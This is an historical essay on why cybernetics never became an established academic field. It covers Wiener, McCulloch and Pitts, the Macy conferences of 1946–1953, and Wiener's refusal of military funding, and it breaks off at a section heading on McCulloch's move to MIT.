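# Why Cybernetics Never Became an Established Field

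## What cybernetics was, and what an established field has

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. Mathematicians, engineers, physiologists and anthropologists developed it during the 1940s, mainly in the United States, Mexico and Britain. Its central idea is circular causality, a loop in which an effect acts back on its cause. Cyberneticians held that a ship's steering engine and a hand reaching for a pencil contain the same kind of loop, and that one body of mathematics could describe both. Many of their ideas passed into engineering, neuroscience, computing and the social sciences, but the field itself gained few lasting departments and little long-term funding.

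Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his friend the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth named cybernetics in the summer of 1947, taking the word from the Greek for steersman. Wiener (1948) explained in *Cybernetics* that every existing term leaned too heavily towards one of the parent sciences. Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist and neurophysiologist at the University of Illinois medical school, chaired the conferences at which many of the founders met. Walter Pitts, a young logician who had studied under the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in Chicago, worked first with McCulloch and then with Wiener. John von Neumann, a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, contributed game theory and a close knowledge of the new computers. The anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson pressed for work on human society. W. Ross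 Ashby, a British psychiatrist, published *Design for a Brain* in 1952. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist from Vienna, later ran the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois.

### Feedback and over-correction

Feedback is an arrangement that measures the result of an action and uses the measurement to correct the next one. Suppose a controller has to bring a quantity from 10 to a target of 20, and at each step it changes the quantity by a fixed multiple k of the remaining error. With k = 0.5, the first correction is half the error of 10, so the quantity moves to 15. It then moves to 17.5 and 18.75, and keeps approaching 20. With k = 2.5, the first correction is 25, so the quantity jumps to 35. The error is now −15 and the next correction is −37.5, which takes the quantity to −2.5. It then jumps to 53.75, moving further from 20 at each step.

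Each step multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the error shrinks toward zero for any k between 0 and 2 and grows without limit for any k above 2. Delay can also keep the quantity from settling. With k = 1 and a fresh measurement, the controller reaches 20 in a single step. If the measurement is always one step old, the quantity goes from 10 to 20, 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10, and then repeats this cycle forever.

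Engineers had long understood much of this, since steam-engine governors and thermostats work by feedback. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, says cybernetics began with the decision to generalize the idea as far as it would go. That decision grew out of a wartime problem. Aircraft had become so fast that a gunner had to aim where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to design a predictor that would calculate this position from the plane's recent track, even when the pilot was curving or dodging.

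Wiener and Bigelow's first designs ran into a trade-off. The better a predictor followed smooth curves, the more readily a small irregularity set it oscillating, and the longer the oscillation lasted. They then used the statistics of past tracks to find the predictor with the smallest average squared error, instead of looking for one that would be best for every track. The military never found enough use for curved-path prediction to justify building special equipment, but Wiener reported that the government used the mathematics to smooth data and that it proved useful in related fields.

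The predictor also had to account for human beings, since one man aimed the gun and another flew the plane. Wiener and Bigelow came to think that feedback governed voluntary movement as well. To test the idea, they asked Rosenblueth whether there was a disorder in which a patient reaching for something overshoots and falls into uncontrollable oscillation. He replied at once that there was. Physicians called it purpose tremor, and it often went with injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) describes such a patient, who sits quietly at rest but cannot bring a glass of water to his mouth. As the glass approaches, his hand swings more and more widely, like the controller with k = 2.5, and the water spills.

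A likeness of this kind doesn't establish a mechanism, and the three men offered their view of the cerebellum only as a suggestion. Wiener and Rosenblueth went further in Mexico in 1946, with experiments on clonus, a rhythmic contraction that a tap can start in a cat's loaded thigh muscle. They measured how single pulses travelled through each part of the nerve and muscle circuit, then applied the method engineers used for oscillating servomechanisms. They calculated a rate of about 13.9 contractions a second. The observed rates ranged from 7 to 30, mostly between 12 and 17. Wiener called the agreement excellent, but the range was wide, and he and Rosenblueth held back publication until they had repeated the work. Still, they had used the theory of machines to make a numerical prediction about an animal, which is more than most later work in cybernetics attempted.

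### The two papers of 1943

The seven-page 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow is mostly a classification of behaviour. Behaviour is active when the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful when an observer can interpret it as directed towards some final condition. Purposeful behaviour involves feedback when signals from the goal correct the action while it is under way. A clock has no purpose of its own because it runs towards no final condition, whereas a target-seeking torpedo does have one. A snake may strike at a frog too quickly for any correction. A cat chasing a mouse corrects its path continuously and also predicts, because it runs to where the mouse will be.

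The argument bore on an old dispute about teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes. Teleology had fallen into disrepute because it seemed to need a cause that came later than its effect. A feedback loop needs no such cause, since the present error produces the present correction. Rosenblueth and colleagues could therefore treat purpose as real and remain determinists. But they conceded that their definition of purposeful behaviour was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", and kept it because they found it useful. They also deliberately left internal structure out of the analysis, which let them put a cat and a torpedo in the same class. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, a reply from a few years later, the philosopher Richard Taylor called the essay highly original and remarked that its suggestions had gained an importance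 not fully apparent at first. Wiener and Rosenblueth regarded the essay as a statement of programme, with a large body of experiments still to come.

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, began with structure. They made five assumptions about a simplified neuron. It fires completely or not at all. A fixed number of its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, must be active at nearly the same moment to make it fire. The only delay that matters is at the synapse. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents firing, and the wiring never changes.

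Such neurons can carry out logic. A neuron with a threshold of two and a synapse from each of two others fires only if both of them fired a moment earlier, which is the logical "and". A threshold of one gives "or", and an inhibitory synapse supplies "not". McCulloch and Pitts proved that propositional logic, with a notation for time, can describe any net without loops. They also proved that every expression in this logic has a net that behaves as it specifies, provided that the expression never calls for firing when there has been no input. Their example was a known illusion, in which a cold object held to the skin for a moment produces a feeling of heat. A net reproduces the illusion if its "heat" neuron fires whenever the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or whenever the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier.

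Nets with loops were much harder to analyse. Activity can travel round a loop indefinitely, so the present state of a net may depend on a stimulus from an unknown time in the past, which amounts to a simple memory. McCulloch and Pitts added that a net equipped with a tape and the means to read and mark it can compute exactly the same numbers as a Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 abstract model of a computer. They did not claim to have described living tissue. They wrote that learning involves lasting physical change, and that their fixed nets were only formally equivalent to nets that learn. Near the end of the paper, they too described purposive behaviour as the activity of a system that reduces a difference between incoming signals and something going on inside it.

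Abraham notes in *(Physio)logical Circuits* that historians and scientists often treat the McCulloch–Pitts paper as a landmark of cybernetics and a foundation of cognitive science. Together, the two papers gave cybernetics two methods, and a researcher could make a career of either without learning the other. One method compared the behaviour of whole systems from outside and ignored their parts, while the other deduced behaviour from an exact description of the parts.

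### What Wiener's book added

*Cybernetics* was published in 1948 and, to general surprise, found a large public. Its eight chapters cover the direction of time, statistical mechanics, prediction, feedback, computing machines, perception, mental illness and society. Its main addition to the papers of 1943 was an account of information as a measurable quantity. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early summary of the movement's ideas, explained that this mattered because closed feedback paths carried information, and energy was irrelevant to how they worked.

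Wiener's unit of information was a single decision between two equally probable alternatives, now called a bit. If a number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, learning which half it lies in gives one unit and learning which eighth gives three, because the amount of information is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of the range that remains. When noise is added to a message, and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution around zero with mean squares a and b, the received signal carries ½ log₂((a + b)/b) units about the message. A message with three times the mean square of the noise yields one unit, and the figure falls towards zero as the noise grows. Engineers could apply this measure to telephone lines, and physiologists could at least hope to apply it to nerves.

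Claude Shannon of Bell Labs published a theory of information in the same year, and Wiener acknowledged that several people had reached the idea at about the same time. Shannon's theory dealt only with the uncertainty that a message removes, regardless of its meaning. In *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a review of Ronald Kline's history of cybernetics in Issues in Science and Technology, David Auerbach argues that this narrowness is the main reason information theory outlasted cybernetics, whose legacy does not rest on any particular set of equations. That is a little unfair to Wiener, whose theory of prediction was exact, but it covered only a small share of what his book discussed. Wiener himself was sceptical about applying the mathematics to society. When Mead and Bateson urged him to take up social problems, he answered that runs of social statistics are too short, and the conditions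 behind them too changeable, to support it.

By the second edition of *Cybernetics* in 1961, Wiener worried instead that the book might seem "trite and commonplace", because engineers had become so familiar with feedback and statistical information. Ideas can evidently become standard without having an academic department of their own.

### What lets a field outlive its founders

Wiener and Rosenblueth had dreamed for years of an institute where independent scientists would work together in the gaps between established subjects. By 1947 they had instead a five-year plan, agreed after negotiations with the Rockefeller Foundation, for each to spend six months of alternate years at the other's institution. Wiener meant to use part of the time at MIT to work on what he called a very difficult problem, how to train newcomers, who would need mathematics, physics and engineering as well as biology,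 psychology and medicine.

Sociologists of science would say that he had found the main one. Björn Hammarfelt surveyed definitions of an academic discipline for the International Society for Knowledge Organization. He finds that the most ambitious definitions stress organization over subject matter, particularly control of degrees, channels of communication and labour markets. In the sociologist Stephen Turner's version, departments award degrees in a subject and employ people who hold those degrees, and students move between universities that recognize the same specialty. This keeps the discipline going even if a particular professor leaves. *Indicators for the Institutionalization of the Social Sciences and Humanities*, from a European research project, uses similar evidence: staff, students, degrees, publication outlets and professional associations.

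For cybernetics the useful tests number six.

| Test | What would count as passing |
|---|---|
| Students and degrees | Several universities award degrees in the subject and teach it from common textbooks |
| Posts | Universities refill a position in the subject when its holder leaves |
| Core funding | Money continues from year to year without depending on one project or one patron |
| Journals | Specialists run periodicals in which publication helps a career |
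| Shared methods and standards | Members broadly agree on what good work looks like and can teach it through worked problems |
| A market for graduates | Employers look for people with this training in particular |

The definitions that Hammarfelt reviews do not include core funding, probably because a department normally has a budget. The test matters for cybernetics because so much of its work depended on foundations and agencies that could stop paying.

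The tests are matters of degree, and some are stricter than others. Jerry Jacobs, another sociologist whom Hammarfelt cites, reserves the word "discipline" for subjects with departments at a large number of universities, a standard that even astronomy might fail. Shared methods may be the least necessary of the six. According to the historian Kurt Danziger, psychology absorbed neighbouring subjects on paper long before it could unite them intellectually, and it flourished while fragmented. A lack of intellectual unity therefore cannot by itself explain why a field disappears. *On Institutionalization of Sociology of Education* describes the opposite case, a Russian specialty that has an agreed subject and concepts but has stagnated because it lacks a coordinated community and university programmes to renew it.

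The philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that a discipline's institutions can keep it going while its theory is in trouble, until a better theory arrives. If the institutions themselves are in trouble, the theory may survive by moving into those of another discipline.

### Timeline, 1942–1976

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1942 | Rosenblueth presents the ideas on feedback and purpose at a Macy Foundation meeting in New York, with McCulloch present |
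| 1943 | The two founding papers appear |
| Winter 1943–44 (Wiener's dating) | Von Neumann and Wiener bring engineers, physiologists and mathematicians together at Princeton |
| 1946 | The Macy conferences on cybernetics begin |
| 1947 | Wiener and Rosenblueth choose the name |
| 1948 | Wiener publishes *Cybernetics*; Shannon publishes his theory of communication |
| 1949 | The Ratio Club, a dining club of British cyberneticians, starts to meet |
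| 1951–52 | Wiener breaks with McCulloch and Pitts |
| 1953 | The Macy conferences end |
| 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop launches artificial intelligence under its own name |
| 1958 | Von Foerster opens the Biological Computer Laboratory at Illinois |
| 1964 | The American Society for Cybernetics forms; Wiener dies |
| 1976 | The Biological Computer Laboratory has closed by this date |

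## The Macy conferences, 1946–1953

Between March 1946 and April 1953 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity in New York, sponsored ten meetings on what became known as cybernetics. Mathematicians, engineers, physiologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists attended by invitation, and the meetings gave the subject much of its early fame. The founders had a patron, a chairman and regular meetings for seven years, but they came away with no shared department, degree or research budget. It isn't obvious that anyone in charge had been trying to get them.

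### A medical foundation and its format

Kate Macy Ladd endowed the Macy Foundation in 1930, in memory of her father, to advance medicine and related sciences. Frank Fremont-Smith, the physician who headed its medical office, thought that specialists in different subjects made progress by talking to one another in small groups. The foundation held about 160 conferences over 19 years. Only ten were on cybernetics, and the rest covered subjects as varied as ageing, blood clotting, liver injury and the nerve impulse.

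*The Coalescence of Cybernetics*, a history by the American Society for Cybernetics, attributes the foundation's interest to Fremont-Smith and his mentor Lawrence Frank, a former executive there. Both men had followed the physiologist Walter Cannon's work on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and other conditions steady. Frank wanted to apply the idea to child development. He and Mead, an old friend, were strong advocates for the social sciences.

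In May 1942 Fremont-Smith invited about twenty people to New York for a meeting on "cerebral inhibition", which in practice meant hypnosis and conditioned reflexes. The planned talks went well, but the guests remembered an unplanned one by Rosenblueth, who described his work with Wiener and Bigelow and argued that goal-seeking in animals and machines depends on circular causality. According to *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (Malapi-Nelson, 2015), a doctoral thesis on the collapse of cybernetics, Rosenblueth left out most of the technical detail because the gun predictor was secret. Mead later said she had been too absorbed to notice that she had broken a tooth. No written record survives, so the meeting is known from such memories and from the paper on purpose that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published the next year.

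McCulloch immediately began asking for another meeting, and Bateson asked for one as soon as the war ended. Fremont-Smith had planned to invite biologists, neurophysiologists and mathematicians, but he added social scientists at Bateson's urging.

The format hardly changed in seven years. A core group of about twenty tried to attend every meeting, and Fremont-Smith planned for no more than five guests at a time, though the number later rose. More than forty guests came overall, most only once. McCulloch chaired all ten meetings, and Fremont-Smith occasionally stepped in as referee. Members gave papers but spent most of each two-day meeting arguing. Fremont-Smith told the first gathering that each group "is an experiment", and that he would arrange more meetings if this one excited them enough.

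According to Malapi-Nelson, the plan was for members to discuss theory together, test it in their own fields between meetings and report back, so that the group could improve the theory. In *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, his address to the last meeting in 1953, McCulloch said that many members did make observations and experiments, but that six months was generally too short to collect enough data. After the fifth meeting they therefore met once a year instead of twice.

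The foundation paid for the meetings, which were held at the Beekman Hotel in New York except for the last, in Princeton, and from 1949 for a published record. The format made no provision for posts, students, laboratories or experiments. McCulloch did his follow-up work in his own laboratory in Chicago, while Wiener, Pitts and Rosenblueth worked at the Institute of Cardiology in Mexico City. The foundation had spent its first fifteen years making grants for medical studies, but in cybernetics it seems to have considered the discussions themselves to be the result it was paying for.

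### Who came, and what they left on paper

Several of the people now most closely associated with cybernetics rarely attended the conferences. *The Macy Conferences*, the American Society for Cybernetics' meeting-by-meeting summary, takes its guest list from the historian Steve Heims's research and treats it as definitive. Its record of the core group's attendance is less certain, because it notes only the absences that Heims and other writers mention.

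| Person | Place in the group | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| McCulloch | Chairman | All ten meetings |
| Wiener | Core member | Absent from the last three |
| Von Neumann | Core member | Absent in 1949 and from the last three |
| Von Foerster | Guest, then core member and editor | From the sixth meeting, in 1949 |
| Claude Shannon | Guest | 1950, 1951 and 1953 |
| W. Ross Ashby | Guest | 1952 only |
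| W. Grey Walter, British robotics pioneer | Guest | 1953 only |

*A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) instead names Ashby, Grey Walter and von Foerster among the scientists at the early meetings of the late 1940s. Stuart Umpleby took his doctorate at Illinois and later became president of the American Society for Cybernetics. According to Heims's list, Ashby and Grey Walter did not attend those meetings. Von Foerster did come in 1949, but that was already the sixth meeting. Umpleby's list resembles a list of famous cyberneticians, and he may have confused the two in memory.

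In 1952 McCulloch opened the ninth meeting by complaining about conflicting schedules and about secrecy that prevented some members, including von Neumann, from discussing their work. A year later he told the group that he wished Wiener were still with them and that Wiener was happily occupied with relativity, but did not mention that the two had fallen out. The foundation reportedly moved the final meeting to Princeton for von Neumann's convenience, but he did not attend.

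The members also came from a narrower range of fields than the conferences' reputation suggests. In his essay *The Macy Conferences*, Whitaker (2003) notes that most were from neurology or psychology, and that the psychologists leaned towards psychotherapy and social questions. Wiener and von Neumann told the first meeting that their theories would be useful in economics and political science, but Whitaker finds no economist or political scientist at any of the ten meetings. He also says that no physical scientist joined the core group, but this overlooks von Foerster, who was a physicist.

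Only the last five meetings have published proceedings. Claus Pias's collected edition has the dates 1946–1953 in its title, but its transcripts start in 1949. The organizers tried to record some of the earlier sessions but got nothing usable. McCulloch wrote long afterwards that "the smoke, the noise, the smell of battle are not printable." He circulated a summary of the first three meetings. A 27-page file on the first, *Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation Meeting #1* (1946), survives among his papers. Mead took notes in a shorthand that nobody else can read.

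By most accounts, the unrecorded meetings were the liveliest. The lack of a published record has made them hard for historians to study, and it must have been a greater problem for anyone who wanted to learn the subject at the time. Until the first volume of transactions appeared in 1950, an outsider could read Wiener's book and the papers of 1943 but could not follow the arguments in which the founders tried to apply them.

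The transcripts are themselves biased toward disagreement, and McCulloch admitted to causing this. He habitually called on whichever member looked ready to object, because he found that this kept everyone alert. The transcripts therefore don't record the views of those who understood and agreed. His own summary of the consensus may overstate the agreement, since he had chaired the group for seven years.

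### Three arguments

In 1949 von Neumann, who could not attend the sixth meeting, sent it a message. He had calculated the number of neurons in the brain and the connections between them, and concluded that there were too few to account for what people can do. He thought some of the work must go on inside the neuron, perhaps in its chemistry. The physiologists liked the idea, but McCulloch did not, because it threatened his and Pitts's model of the all-or-nothing neuron. After some debate Pitts showed that the calculation contained an error, which ended the argument. Everyone present accepted that this answered the objection, though it did not prove that McCulloch's neurons were adequate.

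The group never found a comparable way to settle how people recognize shapes. At the first meeting the psychologist Heinrich Klüver said that his field had no good model of how the brain perceives form. A person recognizes a square whether it is large, small or tilted, though the signals from the eye differ each time. Gestalt psychologists held that the brain responds to the whole pattern and does not assemble it from parts. Wolfgang Köhler, a leader of that school, attributed this to continuous electrical fields in the cortex. McCulloch and Pitts looked for an explanation in networks of separate neurons.

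At the second meeting the members tried to define "field" and "Gestalt", found that they agreed on little, and decided to wait for Köhler. Bateson and the philosopher F. S. C. Northrop wrote to McCulloch that this was a mistake. Bateson feared that the group would be drawn into a dispute within one discipline, and Northrop wanted to keep to harder sciences such as neurophysiology. Köhler came in October 1947. McCulloch and Pitts told him that his theory had no empirical basis, and a long argument followed over whether the brain works continuously or in discrete steps. Köhler showed no interest in returning. His colleague Molly Harrower threatened to resign from the core group. The others persuaded her to stay, but she had left by 1949.

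The dispute came back in 1950, when the physiologist Ralph Gerard argued again that the brain was more continuous than discrete. Bateson asked for clear definitions and reminded the group of what had happened with Köhler. Klüver, who had first raised the question, now said that both theories were too abstract to explain how the visual system sees anything. In his closing summary McCulloch dismissed the Gestalt position, objecting among other things that the supposed fields would have to spread across areas of cortex that are not anatomically continuous. Yet at the same meeting he described strong arguments against his and Pitts's account of how nerve nets recognize shapes and musical chords. He conceded with good humour that science advances by refutation, and after seven years neither side had answered Klüver's question.

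Psychoanalysis divided the group even more persistently, although it began with a promising connection. Lawrence Kubie, a psychiatrist who had also worked in neurology, had suggested early on that nerve impulses might circulate in closed loops within the brain. He later proposed that every neurosis has such a loop at its core, which would explain why neurotic behaviour repeats itself. This resembled McCulloch and Pitts's idea that activity circling in a loop could act as a simple memory. But Kubie also spoke of mental "energy" in Freud's sense, and the mathematicians and physiologists wanted to know what he was measuring.

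In 1950 Pitts told Kubie that he could find no coherent theory in psychoanalysis. Bateson, an anthropologist who usually did not side with the mathematicians, complained that it lacked objectivity. Rosenblueth went further in 1951, saying that a mental event either happens or does not, and that it was nonsense to speak of one that leaves a memory but remains unconscious. Pitts added that psychiatrists had to show that their methods were scientific, or improve them until they were. By 1952 Kubie was playing down his theory and presenting himself as a kind of naturalist who observed emotions.

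Kubie adjusted his language, and the psychologist Alex Bavelas similarly moved from Gestalt ideas towards the vocabulary of information theory. This could be called the beginning of a common standard, though it was the mathematicians' standard, and it spread because Pitts and his allies kept attacking anyone who didn't meet it. It also excluded topics that mattered later, such as the observer's role. Kubie's remarks in 1949 on how an analyst affects the patient led to the conferences' only explicit discussion of that role, and the group then dropped the subject.

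Max Delbrück, a geneticist whom von Neumann had recommended for the core group, attended only once, in 1948, and later told Heims the meeting was "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". The organizers had given the whole first day to language, which may have been a poor introduction for a geneticist. Northrop remained a member but said little after his first talk, having found that his colleagues took no interest in philosophy.

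### Whether the meetings created anything

Whitaker's main argument is that the conferences spread cybernetics but did not create it. Rosenblueth's 1942 talk already contained circular causality, feedback and a respectable account of purpose. The ten meetings added the name and some ideas about information, but otherwise passed on the same principles to more people. The name came almost by accident in 1949. Von Foerster, whose English was still limited, found the official title, "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems", too cumbersome and suggested "Cybernetics", the title of Wiener's new book. The group agreed enthusiastically, and Wiener, by von Foerster's account, left the room to hide his tears.

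Whitaker also observes that nobody left the conferences calling himself a cybernetician. Participants still thought of themselves as mathematicians or psychologists. He takes this as evidence that they were mainly interested in how the new ideas could help their own research.

Events around the second meeting support the view that the conferences were meant to spread ideas. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld had asked for a separate session for social scientists, and Bateson organized it in September 1946. Talcott Parsons and Robert Merton, two of the most prominent sociologists in the country, heard Wiener and von Neumann there but never attended the main series. In October Frank arranged another conference, at the New York Academy of Sciences, with Wiener and McCulloch among the speakers.

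Still, "some ideas about information" is a large exception. McCulloch recalled that by the fifth meeting the members had seen that information, rather than energy, mattered in feedback, and that they then moved on to computers, codes, language and memory. They were among the first to try information theory on problems outside engineering, though they did not invent it.

One of those attempts concerned the capacity of human memory. John Stroud, a guest who studied perception, assumed that the brain stores ten snapshots a second, with perhaps a thousand bits in each. Over sixty years that comes to about 2 × 10¹³ bits. Von Foerster made a separate estimate from the speed of access to memories and the rate at which they fade. McCulloch reported that the figures agreed roughly, at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵. The agreement was loose, since that range spans a factor of a hundred, and both estimates rested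 on guesses about how the brain stores information. But Stroud and von Foerster were at least estimating the same quantity in the same unit, which Köhler and Pitts had not done.

Another exchange began with the psychiatrists, who wanted a common measure of human desires, comparable to price in a market. McCulloch replied that six neurons, arranged in three linked feedback loops, could make an animal prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No scale of value can represent these circular preferences, because A's value would have to be greater than itself. The statistician Leonard Savage met a similar objection in 1951, when he presented a theory of decisions based on a single measure of utility. McCulloch's model of the nervous system bore directly on a question in economics, as the founders had hoped such models would. After his reply, the group wondered whether the pecking order of chickens might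 also be circular, but nobody had adequate data. By then, McCulloch said, they were so weary of far-flung uses of feedback that they agreed to try to drop the subject for the rest of the conference.

The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy later sorted the discussions by topic, and the American Society for Cybernetics reproduces his count. Of about 54 discussions, he assigned 17 to the comparison of brains and computers with logic machines, 11 to human and social communication, 7 to neurosis, 7 to similarities between organisms and machines, and 4 to information theory itself. Dupuy chose the categories himself and explains little about them, but his count suggests that McCulloch's interests took up more of the time than Wiener's did.

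In his closing address to the series of ten meetings, McCulloch, the chairman, said, partly as a joke, that the group's most notable agreement was that they had come to know one another better and "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves". Writers who want to show that the series achieved little usually quote this sentence, but he went on to give a long technical account of matters on which he believed most members agreed, including the definition of negative feedback, the difference between analogue and digital machines, and several kinds of memory. He also said that, apart from tautologies and facts that only one member had observed, the consensus had "never been unanimous". He ended by hoping that by the close of the session they would agree to make very sparing use of the phrase "quantity of information", the term that was supposed to unite them.

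Mead was more disappointed. In a 1968 paper for the first conference of the American Society for Cybernetics, quoted by Umpleby, she recalled that the Macy members had wanted a language abstract enough to cross disciplinary boundaries and had expected to go on to use it for real interdisciplinary research. "Instead, the whole thing fragmented," she wrote. Wiener's book fascinated intellectuals, and for a time his ideas seemed likely to become a general way of thinking, but they did not.

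Umpleby answers that perhaps the movement had never come together. Pickering takes the opposite view in *The Next Macy Conference* (2017), an essay for the magazine Technology and Society. He holds that the engineers, anthropologists and mathematicians at the meetings thought they were doing the same sort of thing, that a shared picture of the world set them apart from their colleagues at home, and that their successors drifted apart when this picture faded. The essay offers no examples from the transcripts, and Delbrück, Köhler and Northrop are hard to fit into its account. But a group with nothing in common is unlikely to have kept returning for seven years to meetings where they were interrupted.

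In a 1976 interview, Mead and Bateson gave an example of how the common language could mislead. The social psychologist Kurt Lewin had taken "feedback" to mean telling a group afterwards how it had behaved, and this sense later circulated at international conferences. Lewin's usage covers reporting results but not continuous correction, so two members could use the word in the same conversation and mean different things. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* said the members would have to learn one another's vocabularies, and they did, but not all of them learned the mathematics behind the terms. In 1952 Bigelow warned the social scientists that they were too fascinated by mathematics.

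### Students, and what would have had to come next

A plausible explanation for the lack of a second generation is that there were no students. The organizers invited people who already had posts and reputations in other subjects. Stafford Beer, a British cybernetician, thought the founders' eminence was a strength because they had no need to prove themselves. But they also had nothing to gain from a new discipline. Hardly anyone at the Beekman Hotel was a young researcher who wanted a career in the subject and so had a reason to press for degrees, journals and jobs in it.

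Pitts, who was in his early twenties at the first meeting, came closest. By October 1946 he had started a doctorate at MIT under Wiener, on three-dimensional networks of neurons. The plan excited the members, and McCulloch remarked that the mathematics for it did not yet exist. But MIT had tailored the degree to Pitts alone, so it did not create a programme that other students could enrol in.

Whether this counts as an oversight depends on what the organizers wanted. At the first meeting Frank called for a more general language than those of the existing disciplines, and Fremont-Smith repeated the call at every later meeting. In 1949 he appealed for the unification of science and described communication between disciplines as perhaps the most urgent need of the age. The American Society for Cybernetics infers that he hoped for a new field. His words fit a more modest aim equally well, since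 people who intend to stay in separate disciplines also need a common language to talk to each other. He used conferences in the same way for blood clotting and liver injury, and nobody expected those to become disciplines. Members of those conferences could take what they learned back to medical schools that already employed them to study these subjects.

Wiener wanted an institute and had thought about how to train people for it. But according to Whitaker, neither he nor von Neumann took an active part in setting up the conferences. Malapi-Nelson says instead that Wiener joined McCulloch in persuading Fremont-Smith. Even in that account, Wiener had no control over the format, and he had left by 1951.

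The absence of students explains a good deal about the conferences but less about the fate of the field. Others could train students later, and some did, including von Foerster at his laboratory in Illinois. Umpleby, one of the graduates, reports that American universities established a few cybernetics programmes and usually closed them when the founders retired or died. Those programmes had students but lacked a university willing to appoint a successor.

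The disagreements over Köhler and Kubie would have made it harder to decide what a beginner should study, but they did not rule out a field either, since psychology had done well while divided. A course could have started from the few problems on which members accepted the same kind of evidence, such as the muscle oscillations Wiener and Rosenblueth had studied in the cat, or the capacity of a network of neurons. It would have needed a textbook, and fellowships to send a young physiologist to Wiener for a year or a young engineer to McCulloch's laboratory. Above all, it would have needed a university willing to create a post and refill it. All this would have cost a patron more than meetings at a hotel, and required a longer commitment.

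By 1953 hardly anyone was left to ask for more conferences. The assistant editor, Hans-Lukas Teuber, found the discussion at the tenth meeting so empty that he threatened to resign if the Macy Foundation published it. The foundation printed only the papers, in 1955. It later turned increasingly from basic science to medical education. American cyberneticians had no society of their own until 1964, and Umpleby says its founders were responding less to the Macy conferences than to fears that the Soviet Union was ahead in cybernetics.

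## Norbert Wiener's refusal of military money and his break with McCulloch

The Macy conferences brought the founders of cybernetics together for a few days a year but gave them nowhere to work together. MIT nearly became such a place in 1951, when McCulloch moved there to join Wiener and Pitts. Within about a year, Wiener had broken off relations with both men and their closest colleagues. He had already announced, in January 1947, that he would publish nothing more that the military might misuse, although the armed services paid for most computer research. His refusal to aid the military and his break with McCulloch had different causes and effects.

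### The letter to a missile engineer

An engineer at Boeing who was working on guided missiles asked Wiener for a copy of an out-of-print paper that Wiener had written for the National Defense Research Committee during the war. Wiener refused and also sent his reply to other scientists. The Atlantic Monthly printed it as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947).

Wiener wrote that scholars customarily share what they know with anyone who seriously asks. But Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving information could have the gravest consequences, and spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect Americans. He also attacked military secrecy, arguing that it had kept even scientists on the same project apart and would eventually kill science if it continued in peacetime. He admitted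 that this criticism sat awkwardly with his own decision to withhold a paper, but answered that "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate."

Wiener's refusal was a formality, since he conceded that the engineer could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort. But he went further and said he did not expect to publish any more work "which may do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists."

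In *Pure Science*, a column in the American socialist paper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called Wiener's refusal honourable but of limited use, and thought that less scrupulous critics had the stronger argument. The difficulty was real for cybernetics, because a general theory of prediction applies to missiles as well as to artificial limbs, and its author can't choose who reads it.

*Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006) reports that Wiener came to see this himself. He reasoned that others would soon reach the same results, perhaps with less concern for the consequences, so it was better to publicize the new machines as much as possible. He wrote and lectured on the dangers of automatic factories. For several years he corresponded with Walter Reuther, leader of the car workers' union, and they considered setting up a permanent council of scientists and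 trade unionists but never did.

### What he gave up and what he kept

Computing was the main field Wiener gave up. Triclot says he left it because its money came mostly from the military and related agencies, and turned to more humanitarian work, such as prostheses for disabled people. Wiener had a considerable stake in computing. In 1940 he had written a memorandum on why computers should be digital, and in a passage of *Cybernetics* later reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he described the fast computing machine as an ideal central nervous system for automatic control.

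Unlike Wiener, von Neumann took government money. When von Neumann started building a computer at Princeton in 1946, Wiener recommended Bigelow, his own wartime partner, as its engineer. The physicist Freeman Dyson, reviewing a biography of Wiener for The New York Review of Books in 2005, writes that the two mathematicians saw little of each other afterwards but still respected each other.

Dyson says that Wiener resolved to have nothing to do with government or industry. That left private foundations to fund his work. Wiener kept his MIT professorship and attended the Macy Foundation's conferences for some years, and his exchange with Rosenblueth in Mexico depended on his negotiations with the Rockefeller Foundation. But the exchange consisted of visits between two laboratories and did not provide a permanent staff.

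Wiener also disliked large research organizations. In a 1958 article he attacked what he called "megabuck" science, in which administrators divided up the work and kept scientists apart to preserve secrecy. Time's *The Danger of Importance* reports a lecture at Wabash College in Indiana in which he warned that scientists' new importance to government and industry could endanger their intellectual health. He said wartime projects had drawn in young men who were not yet able to work independently. Given these views, he was unlikely to build a big laboratory, even with civilian money.

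Wiener applied his refusal only to himself. Late in 1950 he helped persuade MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, which relied on military contracts, to study the nervous system and bring in McCulloch. He could evidently tolerate colleagues who accepted military money, so his 1947 letter does not explain why he later broke with McCulloch.

### McCulloch's move to MIT

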